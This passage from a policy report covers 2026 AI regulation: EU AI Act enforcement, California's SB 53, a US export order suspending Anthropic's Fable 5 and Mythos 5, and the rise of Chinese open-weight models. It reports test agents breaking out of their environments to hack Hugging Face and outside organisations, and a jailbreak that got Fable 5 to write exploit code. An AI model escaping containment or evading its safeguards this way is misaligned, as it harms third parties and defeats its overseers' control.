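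Countries may also interpret the Act's rules for high-risk systems differently. Deirdre Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, writes in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) that the Act's reliance on broad principles creates "uncertainty of application". Each member state must provide a regulatory sandbox, and Ahern warns that companies may pick whichever one suits them if national authorities interpret the Act differently. Frontier developers have less opportunity to do this because the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models, so they cannot choose a lenient lead regulator, as critics say some companies did under the GDPR.

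The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It could now investigate developers, order them to correct failures and fine them for breaching duties that had applied for a year (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

Compliance during that year was patchy. On the day enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin released *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, a report on the training data summaries that developers must publish. The lab had trouble finding even those of Google, Anthropic and Mistral, which had all signed the Code. Without enforcement, signing the Code and obeying the Act were both less of a burden than they appeared.

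Later that month the Commission used its new powers for the first time. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that it asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, access for outside evaluators and how they monitored use of their models. It also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. A company that ignores a request gets another, and then risks a fine for not answering. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission had not written to every developer because it had already been in close contact with some.

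Developers can learn more about the Commission's priorities from these requests, but they don't yet know what it will punish, because it has not decided its first case under the rules for general-purpose AI.

### Does the research exemption cover tests that went wrong?

The first case may concern the escapes in summer 2026, when an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies gave the Commission documents voluntarily, but Constantin reports that the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission wanted to know, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. Formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc.

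The dispute is over two clauses in Article 2 of the AI Act. Article 2(6) exempts models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research. This probably doesn't help OpenAI or Anthropic much, since they build models to sell. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, but not testing "in real world conditions". According to a recital, the EU wanted to respect freedom of science and avoid undermining research.

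The companies have a good argument that Article 2(8) exempts them, because they were testing the models when the break-ins happened. The exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, but that exception may not apply here. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulated environment, meant to gather data on how a system performs, and the companies had intended to keep their agents inside the test environment.

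The Commission could reply that the incidents reveal a failure that the exemption does not excuse. The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. Stanciuc writes that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is stronger for a model that a company already sells in Europe, or that its staff already use in their work, than for one that is only an experiment. Euractiv also reports that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, but a cautious company might do that without conceding that the Act applied.

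Moving the tests to another country would not help, because the companies are based in the United States and would still be selling models in Europe. The uncertainty could still affect safety, because a developer that tests its models' hacking abilities aggressively and tells the public when something goes wrong gives regulators more to investigate than one that tests little and discloses less. If the Commission punishes OpenAI and Anthropic without explaining what adequate containment would have been, other developers may conclude that they should run fewer tests or keep quiet. If it sets a containment standard, careful developers would have an advantage because they could meet it more easily. So far there is no evidence of either effect.

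### Predictions of departure from California

In California, the warnings that companies would leave were about SB 1047, a bill that never became law. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in 2024, and it would have applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have attached heavy liability to "reasonable care", the sort of uncertain legal standard that Calfee and Craswell studied.

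In August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices because of uncertainty about regulation in California. Wiener answered that leaving would achieve nothing, because the bill applied to any company doing business in California. He added that the industry had made the same prediction about the state's data privacy law and been wrong.

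Like OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. Anthropic secured amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported it even though it would have applied to his company, xAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

### What laboratories did after SB 53

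A year later Newsom signed a milder law by Wiener, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All developers of models above the same threshold of 10^26 operations must publish a report with each new model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for the companies it covers.

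Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI instead asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with the federal government. This would have suited OpenAI, which had signed the Code, better than Meta, which had not. But both companies responded mildly after the law passed, and the large laboratories published frameworks instead of leaving California.

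SB 53 is not a fair test of the predictions about SB 1047, because it dropped the audits and the broad duty of reasonable care, and mostly required laboratories to publish and follow the kind of safety policies that the leading ones already had. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international AI rules, similarly finds that the strongest state bills have failed, while modest ones that resemble industry practice have become law. SB 53 was also both clearer and lighter than SB 1047, so the companies' calm reaction doesn't show whether the clarity or the lighter requirements mattered more to them.

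Even SB 53, which requires companies to follow their own safety frameworks, left some room for argument. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Such a law may encourage companies to promise less or write more vaguely, because precise commitments carry more legal risk than vague ones.

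### New York and the federal effort to override state laws

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original version would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law much closer to California's SB 53. The final version gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and takes effect in January 2027. A developer that already complies with SB 53 will have little extra to do.

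The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters also failed to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal those laws by itself.

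The White House then published a framework in 2026 asking Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens. AI Central's *Becoming Ungovernable* calls the framework's boundary between federal and state power too vague to serve as a blueprint for legislation. Trade groups whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI still welcomed it. The framework appeals to companies that want one national rule, but until Congress acts, it makes them less certain how long the state laws will last. They can hardly use that as a reason to stop complying, since SB 53 applies in the meantime.

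Some in the industry spent money on changing the law rather than leaving its reach. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political group called Leading the Future. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Meta set up its own political group in California. The earlier theory left out lobbying as an alternative to moving, and this option suits large developers whether or not they are careful.

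### Did any laboratory move?

No frontier laboratory is known to have moved its research out of California because of SB 1047 or SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco, and Google and Meta in Silicon Valley. The departures and threats to leave that made the news had other causes.

Musk announced in July 2024 that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and the social network X to Texas, and blamed a Californian law about transgender pupils. The following month he supported SB 1047. xAI's parent company is in Texas because xAI later merged with SpaceX. xAI's largest training cluster is in Memphis, Tennessee, where it could get a building and electricity quickly. xAI sued California over a law on disclosing training data.

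OpenAI's most serious threat to leave California concerned corporate law. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving because the attorney general might block its plan to change from a charity-controlled company into a more conventional business. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave. The attorney general allowed the restructuring the next month and said OpenAI had promised to stay in the state.

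Taxes led some wealthy people to leave California, but their laboratories stayed. Around the end of 2025, when campaigners proposed a one-off tax on the state's billionaires, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, moved some of their personal companies out of California, but Google's researchers did not move.

### How much a sales-based law can prevent

Wiener's argument that leaving achieves little also applies to the EU. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out that the AI Act's systemic-risk rules already cover foreign developers who put a model on the European market. A company that moved its researchers anyway would risk losing those who don't want to move, a serious loss in a field where a few thousand people have most of the relevant experience.

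Moving may still offer some benefits. SB 53's whistleblower protections probably matter most to employees in California, so a laboratory that moved to another state might escape some of them. A developer may also believe that politicians listen more to companies that could leave. These benefits seem small next to the cost of moving a frontier laboratory, and no developer has moved to gain them.

Meta's conduct in Europe shows why Wiener's argument is incomplete. A developer can leave its researchers where they are and withhold a model from the territory. This costs much less than moving, and the developer can reverse it in a day. People who lose access may then turn to another developer, who could be more or less careful than the first.

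Withholding a model works best when the market is small compared with the rest of the developer's business, or when the product earns little there. Meta gave away its Llama weights, so it lost hardly any direct revenue by withholding them from Europeans. Anthropic and OpenAI sell subscriptions and access to their models, so they lose customers with every month of delay. That may be one reason Meta withheld more than they did. All three would find it much harder to withhold a model from California, where many of their customers, investors and employees live.

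### The four questions

In the EU, developers were unsure what standard they had to meet, first for training on personal data and later for managing systemic risk. The scope of the research exemption is still in dispute, and the Commission has not yet shown how it will enforce the AI Act. In California, SB 1047 set an unclear standard, but the bill never took effect. SB 53 is clearer, though nobody knows whether Congress will override it.

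The frontier laboratories stayed in California and kept selling in Europe, but Meta withheld models from European developers and other companies delayed some launches by weeks or months. Any gain went to rivals that were available at the time, such as OpenAI when Claude 3 Opus was delayed, and Mistral or Alibaba when Meta withheld Llama models.

There is little sign that these rivals were less careful about safety than the companies that held back, although the worry about unclear rules depends on that difference. Meta withheld the most and had one of the lower safety grades among American developers. Anthropic, which had the highest grade, usually launched its models in Europe without delay.

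Uncertainty probably caused some of the European delays, because companies held back less in Britain under a similar law, and less everywhere as regulators explained their rules. Strictness better explains xAI's decision to sign only part of the Code and much of Meta's refusal to sign it. Neither uncertainty nor strictness has made a frontier laboratory leave California.

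## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models and the turn to Chinese open weights

The US government's most forceful action against a frontier model came in a private letter that Anthropic had to obey the same evening, whereas the EU and California debated their AI laws in public long before enforcing them. Anthropic's customers lost two leading models without warning while Chinese developers were offering increasingly capable open-weight models. If unpredictable enforcement sends business to developers with weaker safeguards, the effect should be clearer in this episode than it was in the European delays.

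### From the executive order to the shutdown

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether the government considered its model a "covered frontier model", give officials access for up to 30 days before other partners received it, and work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests to decide which models were covered. The order stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

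Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend software. Fable 5 was for the public, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling dangerous hacking. The company had tested these safeguards with the US and British governments before the release. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company as saying the US government had approved the release.

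At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban applied wherever the person was and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the time allowed for compliance at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

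### How an "is informed" letter works

American exporters normally check published rules to find out whether they need a licence for a particular product, country or customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security can also use an "is informed" letter to notify one company privately that it now needs a licence for something the letter describes. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the bureau has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and that a public rule often follows.

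Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, told a House hearing that these letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). Members of Congress had asked in a letter of 18 June whether the Commerce Department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law requires before it controls an emerging technology (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). Kessler said that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required.

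Lutnick cited two legal powers. One lets the bureau require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technologies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as unprecedented to use these powers against every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

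It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. The bureau had long held that remote use of software was not an export, and Chinese companies rented American chips in Malaysia on the same reasoning. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on enough of another model's answers, a technique called distillation. But the essay argues that the rules do not count giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version of a program as an export, even though engineers can reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued the government on 23 June, partly on these grounds.

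### The jailbreak report and the Pentagon dispute

Lutnick wrote that foreign military intelligence services might get hold of the models' abilities. The immediate cause of the order was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that NSA reviewers shared the concern. A congresswoman asked Kessler whether Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order by contacting the White House. Kessler answered that it "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had made its own assessment.

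Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed the assessment. The company complained that the letter gave no details of the danger. It understood that the jailbreak was to ask Fable 5 to read code and fix the flaws in it, which people who defend computer systems do every day. It also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule that recalled any model with a narrow jailbreak would halt almost every new release. In later tests, Anthropic found that eight other models could produce the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, and Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

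Anthropic had a clear incentive to play the finding down, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude "for any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution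 about national security. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

The lesson for other developers depends on why officials issued the order. If they were punishing Anthropic, its competitors could protect themselves by staying on good terms with the White House, but if they were worried about jailbreaks, every developer was at risk.

### GPT-5.6 and the withdrawal of the order

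OpenAI had a new model ready in late June, and the White House asked it to limit the release to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request before a launch. OpenAI agreed and gave GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, but that cooperating was the best way to reach a wider release within weeks.

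*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on the same day the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company promised to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious use, and work with officials on standards for future releases.

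Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for reimposing the requirement and offered no hearing or appeal.

### The framework stays secret

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the government let big companies preview the framework but largely left out open-source developers.

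The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents. In September the government gave it 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). By early November, the White House had declined to produce the key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

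The framework is also less voluntary than its name suggests. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the path in the executive order.

### What was uncertain, and for whom

The letter was very strict, and it was clear enough that on the evening of 12 June Anthropic knew exactly what it had to do. Anthropic did not know what the government would do next, and this involved all four kinds of uncertainty.

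Enforcement became the hardest part of regulation to predict. Ten days after disclaiming any licensing requirement, the government imposed one on a single company, and competitors could not rule out being next. Nobody outside the government knew how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify a recall. The order's scope depended on a disputed meaning of "export", and future policy depended on a framework that officials had not finished.

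The finished framework may have settled some of this uncertainty for the large developers that read it. Smaller and open-source developers still have to guess. This gives large companies an advantage, much as the GDPR did, regardless of how careful they are.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI responded by moving abroad. Both gave the government earlier access to their models and accepted delays of a few weeks. Anthropic still launched Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in the first eleven days of September. The claim that regulatory uncertainty moves frontier AI toward developers with weaker safety cultures therefore depends on whether customers switched to those developers.

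Customers that switched during the 18-day shutdown were reacting mainly to a ban, because the model was unavailable. Uncertainty better explains why customers switched after 1 July, when Fable 5 was back but could become unavailable again at any time. The five senators who wrote in August were worried about the customers that switched later.

### Zhipu's opening

One day after the shutdown, the Beijing company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.AI, released its open-weight model GLM-5.2. Its founder called the American restrictions "deeply regrettable" and emphasised his own model's openness. Shen (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* that Lizzi Lee, a specialist on China's economy at the Asia Society, thought a rise in Zhipu's share price showed that investors had understood the opportunity at once. In July, PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward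 Open-Source Models* (2026) cited an Agence France-Presse report of a sharp shift in industry sentiment.

Share prices and sentiment show only what people expected customers to do. A customer that needed to replace Fable 5 on 13 June could still use Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 instead of a Chinese model. Opus 4.8 was the easiest choice for anyone who already had a contract with Anthropic.

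### What the OpenRouter figures count

The most widely cited usage data come from OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many companies' models. It measures use in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Yicai Global reported figures for September in *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and for November in *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

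| Trillions of tokens | Week to 13 September | Week to 22 November |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 61.2 | 111.2 |
| American models | 21.8 | 19.2 |
| Not in either sum | 44.0 | 79.6 |
| All models | 127 | 210 |

The Chinese and American totals leave out more than a third of all tokens and almost certainly cover only the top-ranked models. For November, Yicai Global gives the Chinese total when reporting that six of the top nine models were Chinese, and the American total when reporting on the other three. In September, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna alone handled 18.2 trillion tokens. If the American total of 21.8 trillion covered every American model, the rest, including Anthropic's, would have handled only 3.6 trillion combined.

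The missing tokens could change the result for September. If they had all gone to American models, the United States would have led by about 66 trillion to 61 trillion. They could not have changed the result for November, because the top Chinese models alone handled 53% of all tokens. China did lead on the platform by then, but the ratio of almost six to one exaggerates its lead.

The lead also began too early for the order to have caused it. Chinese models had come first for 20 weeks in a row in September's figures and for 30 in November's. Both counts put the start of the lead in the week ending 3 May, almost six weeks before Lutnick's letter.

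The order could still have widened the lead. Testing this would require weekly figures from just before and just after 12 June, which the September and November reports do not include. Even those figures might not show whether the order had an effect, because use changes so much from week to week. The American sum rose by 32% in the week to 13 September and by almost 30% in the week to 22 November, with no comparable government action to explain either rise.

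OpenRouter's data also covers only part of the market. It excludes requests sent directly to a developer, use through large cloud providers, and consumer apps such as ChatGPT. It therefore omits both a bank with an Anthropic contract and a company that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own servers.

### Price and quality

Price is a simpler explanation for the Chinese lead. About 90% of the volume of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash came from cache reads, in which a service reuses text it has already processed. DeepSeek charged around 0.6 US cents per million tokens for these, while OpenAI's launch price was 10 cents on GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family. Prices as low as DeepSeek's encourage people to send requests they would not otherwise send, so a large share of tokens can represent a small share of spending.

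Customers were willing to accept the cheaper models because their quality was good enough. No Chinese developer made the top five in OpenRouter's September capability ranking, and only Zhipu and Moonshot AI made the top ten. But the developers of one open-source project told Yicai that Chinese models could already do most ordinary application work, and that only complex tasks justified paying tens of times more. A year before the November figures, only one Chinese model had been in OpenRouter's top nine. Chinese models have improved a great deal since, and would probably have gained users whatever Washington did.

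Xiong Wei, an analyst at the bank UBS, noticed that overseas companies' interest in Chinese models accelerated significantly from May to June. This only partly fits the senators' argument, because May came before the order. Xiong attributed the change to companies wanting more for their money.

### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the CCP published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had opened the investigation in April. The committees found that this use was already widespread and hard to track. They attributed it to the models' low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance, and found that no American open-weight model could compete at the same price.

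In October 2025, eight months before the order, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, described Alibaba's Qwen as "fast and cheap", a remark the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) quoted in an April letter to the company. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb's customised versions of Qwen handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The lawmakers' other examples were DoorDash, which had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

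The chairmen may not have wanted to blame a Republican administration for driving companies to Chinese models, but Chesky gave his reason before the administration issued the June 2026 order.

Companies that adopt Chinese models still face political uncertainty. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees recommended barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months. Some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. A legally cautious American company therefore has reasons to avoid both Fable 5 and Qwen.

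### Routine use and the frontier

Answering guests' questions and summarising support calls are routine uses, so they affect frontier development mainly through the revenue they bring developers. Chinese developers earn little when customers run the models themselves. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, told the committees that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

Developers do earn money when they host the models. A UBS survey found that most Chinese developers had gross profit margins between 20% and 40%, while the House chairmen wrote that leading developers were making heavy losses with state support. Both claims could be right, because gross margins leave out the cost of research. Either way, income from very cheap tokens is unlikely to pay for much frontier training.

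Chinese developers have come close to the frontier in one dangerous area, cyber exploitation. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits on its own about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. This is worrying because Zhipu has published the model's weights.

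The June order is unlikely to have caused Chinese developers' progress. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 a day after the shutdown, so it must have trained the model beforehand, and revenue from customers Anthropic lost over 18 days could hardly have funded the next one. The House chairmen attribute much of China's progress to distillation from American models. If the chairmen are right, cutting off foreign access to Fable 5 would have slowed Chinese developers by leaving them fewer answers to train on.

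### Who had the weaker safeguards?

Customers who moved from Fable 5 to Chinese open weights probably got weaker safeguards against misuse. Fable 5's classifiers ran on Anthropic's servers, where users could not remove them. The House chairmen estimate that someone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

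The difference matters much less to most of the customers the committees studied. A company that uses Qwen to summarise phone calls has little use for a classifier that blocks hackers. The danger from open weights comes mainly from people who seek them out to do harm, and those people could already download Kimi K2.7 before 12 June.

The order also doesn't show that Anthropic was more careful than the companies that might have gained from it. The government acted because it thought Anthropic's safeguards had failed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to pause the release. This conflicts with Reuters' source, who said the government had approved the release. If the official was right, Anthropic took a risk that a more legally cautious company might have avoided. It may have been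 convinced by its tests that Fable 5 was safe, or it may have been overconfident.

OpenAI accepted a similar request two weeks later and held its model back. It did not lose its customers by waiting. By September, GPT-5.6 Luna was the most used model on OpenRouter, ahead of every Chinese model.

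## Open or closed release as a response to unclear rules

Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline within hours of the June order because the model ran only on servers that the company and its partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, people with copies could have kept using them. A developer that fears sudden or unclear rules can therefore change its legal position by choosing whether to publish its weights, without relocating.

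### How publication changes a developer's legal position

The developer of a closed model can see what its users ask for, close the accounts of people who misuse the model, and add safeguards quickly. Because it has these powers, a regulator can order it to monitor its users, and a court can ask why it ignored misuse it could see.

A developer that publishes its weights gives up these powers, so a government gains little by ordering it to use them. American export rules also exclude software and technology that anyone can freely obtain. The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted exports of the most capable closed weights but not of published ones.

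The people who run an open-weight model are usually the first held responsible for what they do with it, but the developer may be responsible too. SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, would have kept the original developer responsible for versions that others had modified cheaply. A future law could do the same, and a developer cannot change weights it has already published to meet a new standard. This uncertainty gives cautious developers a reason to keep their weights closed, but bolder developers who fear a ban on open release have a reason to publish soon.

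### The AI Act's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act places fewer obligations on some developers who publish their models' weights. According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, the developer of an exempt open-source model need not keep technical documentation, supply information to companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative if it is based elsewhere. The reasoning is that open models help research and are already fairly transparent. The developer must still have a copyright policy and summarise its training data, because published weights reveal little about that data.

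A model qualifies only if its weights, architecture and instructions for use are public and its developer does not charge for it, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that a model is also excluded if its licence allows only research or non-commercial use, or requires companies with more than a certain number of users to get separate permission. Meta's Llama licence sets such a threshold at 700 million monthly users, so Llama would probably not qualify even though anyone can download it.

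The Act's open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Publishing the weights does not reduce the harm a dangerous model can do, and may make that harm harder to prevent. One of the Act's recitals states that compliance measures may be harder to implement after an open-source release.

Responsibility for modified copies is a weak point. The Commission's non-binding guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a developer mainly if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power that the original training used. For a model at the Act's systemic-risk threshold, a third of that computing power would cost several million dollars at typical rental prices. The House chairmen put the cost of stripping a model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars. Someone could therefore remove the safeguards without taking on any of a developer's duties, and the original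 developer would have no control over the result.

The exemption gives frontier developers little reason to release their best models openly, because those models exceed the threshold and face the same systemic-risk duties either way. The exemption matters more for smaller models.

### Meta turns away from open models

In 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave commercial reasons for publishing Llama. He said that Meta's business did not rely on selling access to models, so giving them away cost it little revenue, and that he did not want the company to depend on a competitor's closed system. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published because more powerful AI would raise new safety concerns. He also told investors that sharing very large models might mainly help competitors. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, a leading model, without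 downloadable weights and said it hoped to open later versions.

Unclear law does not explain this change well. Meta complained of legal uncertainty when it refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, also in July 2025, but closing its models would not have reduced its duties under the AI Act. Zuckerberg cited safety and competition, and competition became more important as Meta spent heavily on AI and began selling access to its models.

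### OpenAI publishes two smaller models

OpenAI moved in the other direction in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* notes that both use the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, as does Alibaba's Qwen 3.6. That January, soon after DeepSeek's open R1 model became popular, Sam Altman had written that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. At the release, he said he wanted the world to build on American open models.

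The release does not look like an attempt to publish before a ban. Two weeks earlier, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had encouraged open-weight models. OpenAI had also postponed the launch for more safety tests, and Altman noted that weights can't be taken back once released. To imitate a malicious user, OpenAI's researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's "High" danger level. OpenAI kept its best models closed and gave away ones that would win over developers without replacing the models it sold.

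### Alibaba closes its best model and Moonshot opens one

In November 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights and said it rivalled the leading American models, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Alibaba might have held the weights back out of caution, because China was then consulting on new export controls, but it had also kept its earlier Max models closed, starting with Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025. It can charge for access to its strongest model through its large cloud business, while the many smaller models it publishes attract developers who may later become customers.

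Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. By early December the model ranked first among open-weight models on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The precaution suits open release because it applies to every copy of the model, unlike a classifier that runs on a developer's server. However, someone with enough data and skill could teach the material to the model again.

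Moonshot gave up some performance to make its model safer, so a developer can release a model openly and still take care over safety. But the precaution achieved little, because the previous model had scored only 33% and the new one was still far better at hacking. A closed developer could have removed the same material, added classifiers and account checks, and kept the option of withdrawing the model.

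### China's draft export controls

From the summer of 2026, Chinese developers had reason to expect restrictions. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks, beginning in June 2026, about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both open and closed. Officials had decided nothing, and the options ranged from light registration to keeping the best future models in China. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu took part in the talks.

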